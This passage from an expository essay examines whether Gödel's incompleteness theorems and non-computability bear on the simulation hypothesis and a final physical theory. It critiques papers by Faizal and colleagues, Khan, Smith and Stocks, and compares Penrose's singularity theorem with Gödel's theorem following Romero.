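That reason is weaker than it looks. The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following definite rules. *Hypercomputation* distinguishes this thesis from claims about the physical world, and notes that it is unclear what the thesis would imply about our universe if true. The logician Georg Kreisel formulated one such physical claim, that every discrete system governed by mechanical laws behaves computably. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a broader one, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every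 finitely realisable physical system. Either claim could be false even if people can calculate only what Turing machines can.

Chance would make Kreisel's claim false in an uninteresting way. If radioactive atoms decay at random, almost certainly no program outputs the exact record of an endless series of decays. Kreisel therefore also considered a version for systems that involve chance, which covers each of their possible behaviours. A computer with a source of random numbers could still produce records statistically indistinguishable from real ones, so randomness alone is a poor objection to the simulation hypothesis.

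Kiefer's paper mentions a more serious candidate. In one approach to quantum gravity, a prediction is a sum over all possible four-dimensional space-times, including ones with different topologies, or overall shapes. No algorithm can tell, for every pair of space-times, whether they have the same topology, so Robert Geroch and James Hartle argued in 1986 that no computer could calculate the theory's predictions. Their argument concerns the quantities the theory predicts, not the sentences it proves, so it is a better reason to doubt that a computer could simulate the universe. But it applies to particular formulations of a theory that nobody has confirmed, and a better formulation might avoid the sum.

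Experiments could not directly settle whether nature is computable. For any finite list of results, a program exists that prints it, so no such list could prove that a process was non-computable, and no finite list could prove that nature is computable either. Evidence of non-computability would have to be indirect, through a well-confirmed theory whose laws had non-computable consequences. Redden's reply therefore leaves the simulation hypothesis neither refuted nor supported by the incompleteness theorems.

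### "Non-algorithmic understanding"

Faizal and colleagues write that reality at its deepest level requires a description in terms of "non-algorithmic understanding". They connect this with Lucas and Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can see truths no machine can prove, so a reader could take their paper to mean that the universe depends on human minds.

Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, calls the paper by Faizal and colleagues "a genuinely important step" and asks them to rule out that reading. On Khan's interpretation, the understanding belongs to nature itself. Khan proposes that something like consciousness operates in a platonic realm outside space-time and generates first information and then the physical world. Human consciousness would be a local and limited form of it. Faizal and colleagues thank Khan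 in their companion paper for discussions and for sharing papers on undecidability.

Khan's proposal at least makes clear what kind of thing T would have to be if it helped produce the universe. In logic, though, a truth predicate is only vocabulary. Adding one can let a theory prove more about numbers, but it does not create them. The idea that a truth predicate could generate a world is an added premise, which neither Khan nor Faizal and colleagues derive from a limitative result.

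In *The Meta-Theory of Everything and The Retreat into Mysticism*, the philosophers Smith and Stocks agree that an algorithmic theory of quantum gravity would leave some truths undecided. But they reject the appeal to non-algorithmic understanding, because Faizal and colleagues do not explain what it is, how it works or how we have access to it. They call it "a promissory note issued against an unidentified bank" and compare it with the vital force that some thinkers once invoked to explain life. They also fear that defenders of a final theory could excuse any failure by blaming a missing non-algorithmic part. They would rather accept undecidability and keep building the best approximations we can.

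Their complaint is fair, but they concede too much. They allow that black-hole microstates may be undecidable in principle, which neither paper by Faizal and colleagues shows. They also compare an undecidable question to asking for a particle's exact position and momentum. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, a particle does not have both at once. But a program either halts or runs forever, even if ZFC cannot prove that it runs forever, so they mistake a limit on what can be proved for a missing fact.

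### Singularities and incomplete models

Faizal and colleagues begin their paper with singularities, such as the centre of a black hole, where general relativity breaks down. Physicists often describe singularities as places or objects, and some philosophers take this literally. One has argued that the singularity at the beginning of the universe emitted particles at random. Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, argues that this misreads the mathematics. In his view, the singularity theorems show that certain models are incomplete, not that singularities exist.

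Roger Penrose proved the first of these theorems in 1965. It concerns a region where gravity is so strong that even light sent outward from a closed surface converges. Let θ be the rate at which a bundle of light rays spreads out, which is negative if the rays converge, and let λ measure distance along the rays. If gravity never pushes light rays apart, then

dθ/dλ ≤ −θ²/2.

Therefore 1/θ rises by at least 1/2 for each unit of λ. If θ starts at a negative value θ₀, then 1/θ reaches 0, and θ becomes infinitely negative, by the time λ reaches 2/|θ₀|. At that point neighbouring rays cross. If every ray continued that far, the boundary of the region that the surface can influence would be finite. Penrose also assumed that space is infinite and that its state at one moment determines the whole history of the model. These assumptions rule out such a finite boundary, so at least one light ray must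 end after a finite distance, with no way to extend it.

The theorem does not describe what is at the end of the ray, or even imply that the curvature becomes infinite there. Romero separates the axioms of general relativity that define mathematical structures from those that link the structures to physical things, and concludes that the theorem is about the structures. Where the model ends, general relativity cannot describe matter or fields, because their energy depends on a geometry that the model no longer defines. Questions such as what finally happens to matter inside a black hole are still meaningful, and a better theory might answer them.

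Romero compares this with Gödel's theorem. Both results apply under very general conditions, and both use a theory's own resources to show that there is something it cannot do. Neither supplies what is missing. But he also lists differences:

| | Gödel's first theorem | Penrose's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What is incomplete | A formal system: some sentences are neither provable nor refutable | A model of space-time: some light rays end |
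| Source | A sentence about its own provability | Gravity that focuses light |
| Scope | Every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic | Models that satisfy the theorem's physical assumptions |
| Possible escape | None: a stronger system has its own undecided sentences | Models that break an assumption, or a better theory |

Romero is less convincing when he calls self-reference the deepest link between the two theorems, arguing that general relativity predicts the limits of its own validity. He had earlier written that Penrose's result does not rely on self-reference at all, and the proof supports that earlier statement, since it never represents general relativity's own sentences or proofs.

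Gödel's incompleteness and the incompleteness of a singular space-time also differ in a way that matters for claims about reality. Peano arithmetic leaves its Gödel sentence undecided, but the standard model is not missing any numbers, and the sentence is either true or false in it. A singular space-time is a model with something missing, so a statement about the region beyond its edge has nothing in the model to describe. Calling both "incomplete" can wrongly suggest that Gödel found a gap in the numbers themselves, or that Penrose found an unprovable truth about black holes.

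Romero thinks the incompleteness of a singular model is a defect in how it represents space-time. This also goes beyond the theorem, because someone could reply that general relativity is exactly right and space-time itself ends. He has good reasons for his view, since Hawking's prediction that black holes radiate implies that they have entropy, which suggests that space-time has a finer structure than general relativity describes. But he admits that the singularity theorems do not bear on that structure and that nothing guarantees that anyone can formulate a theory without singularities.
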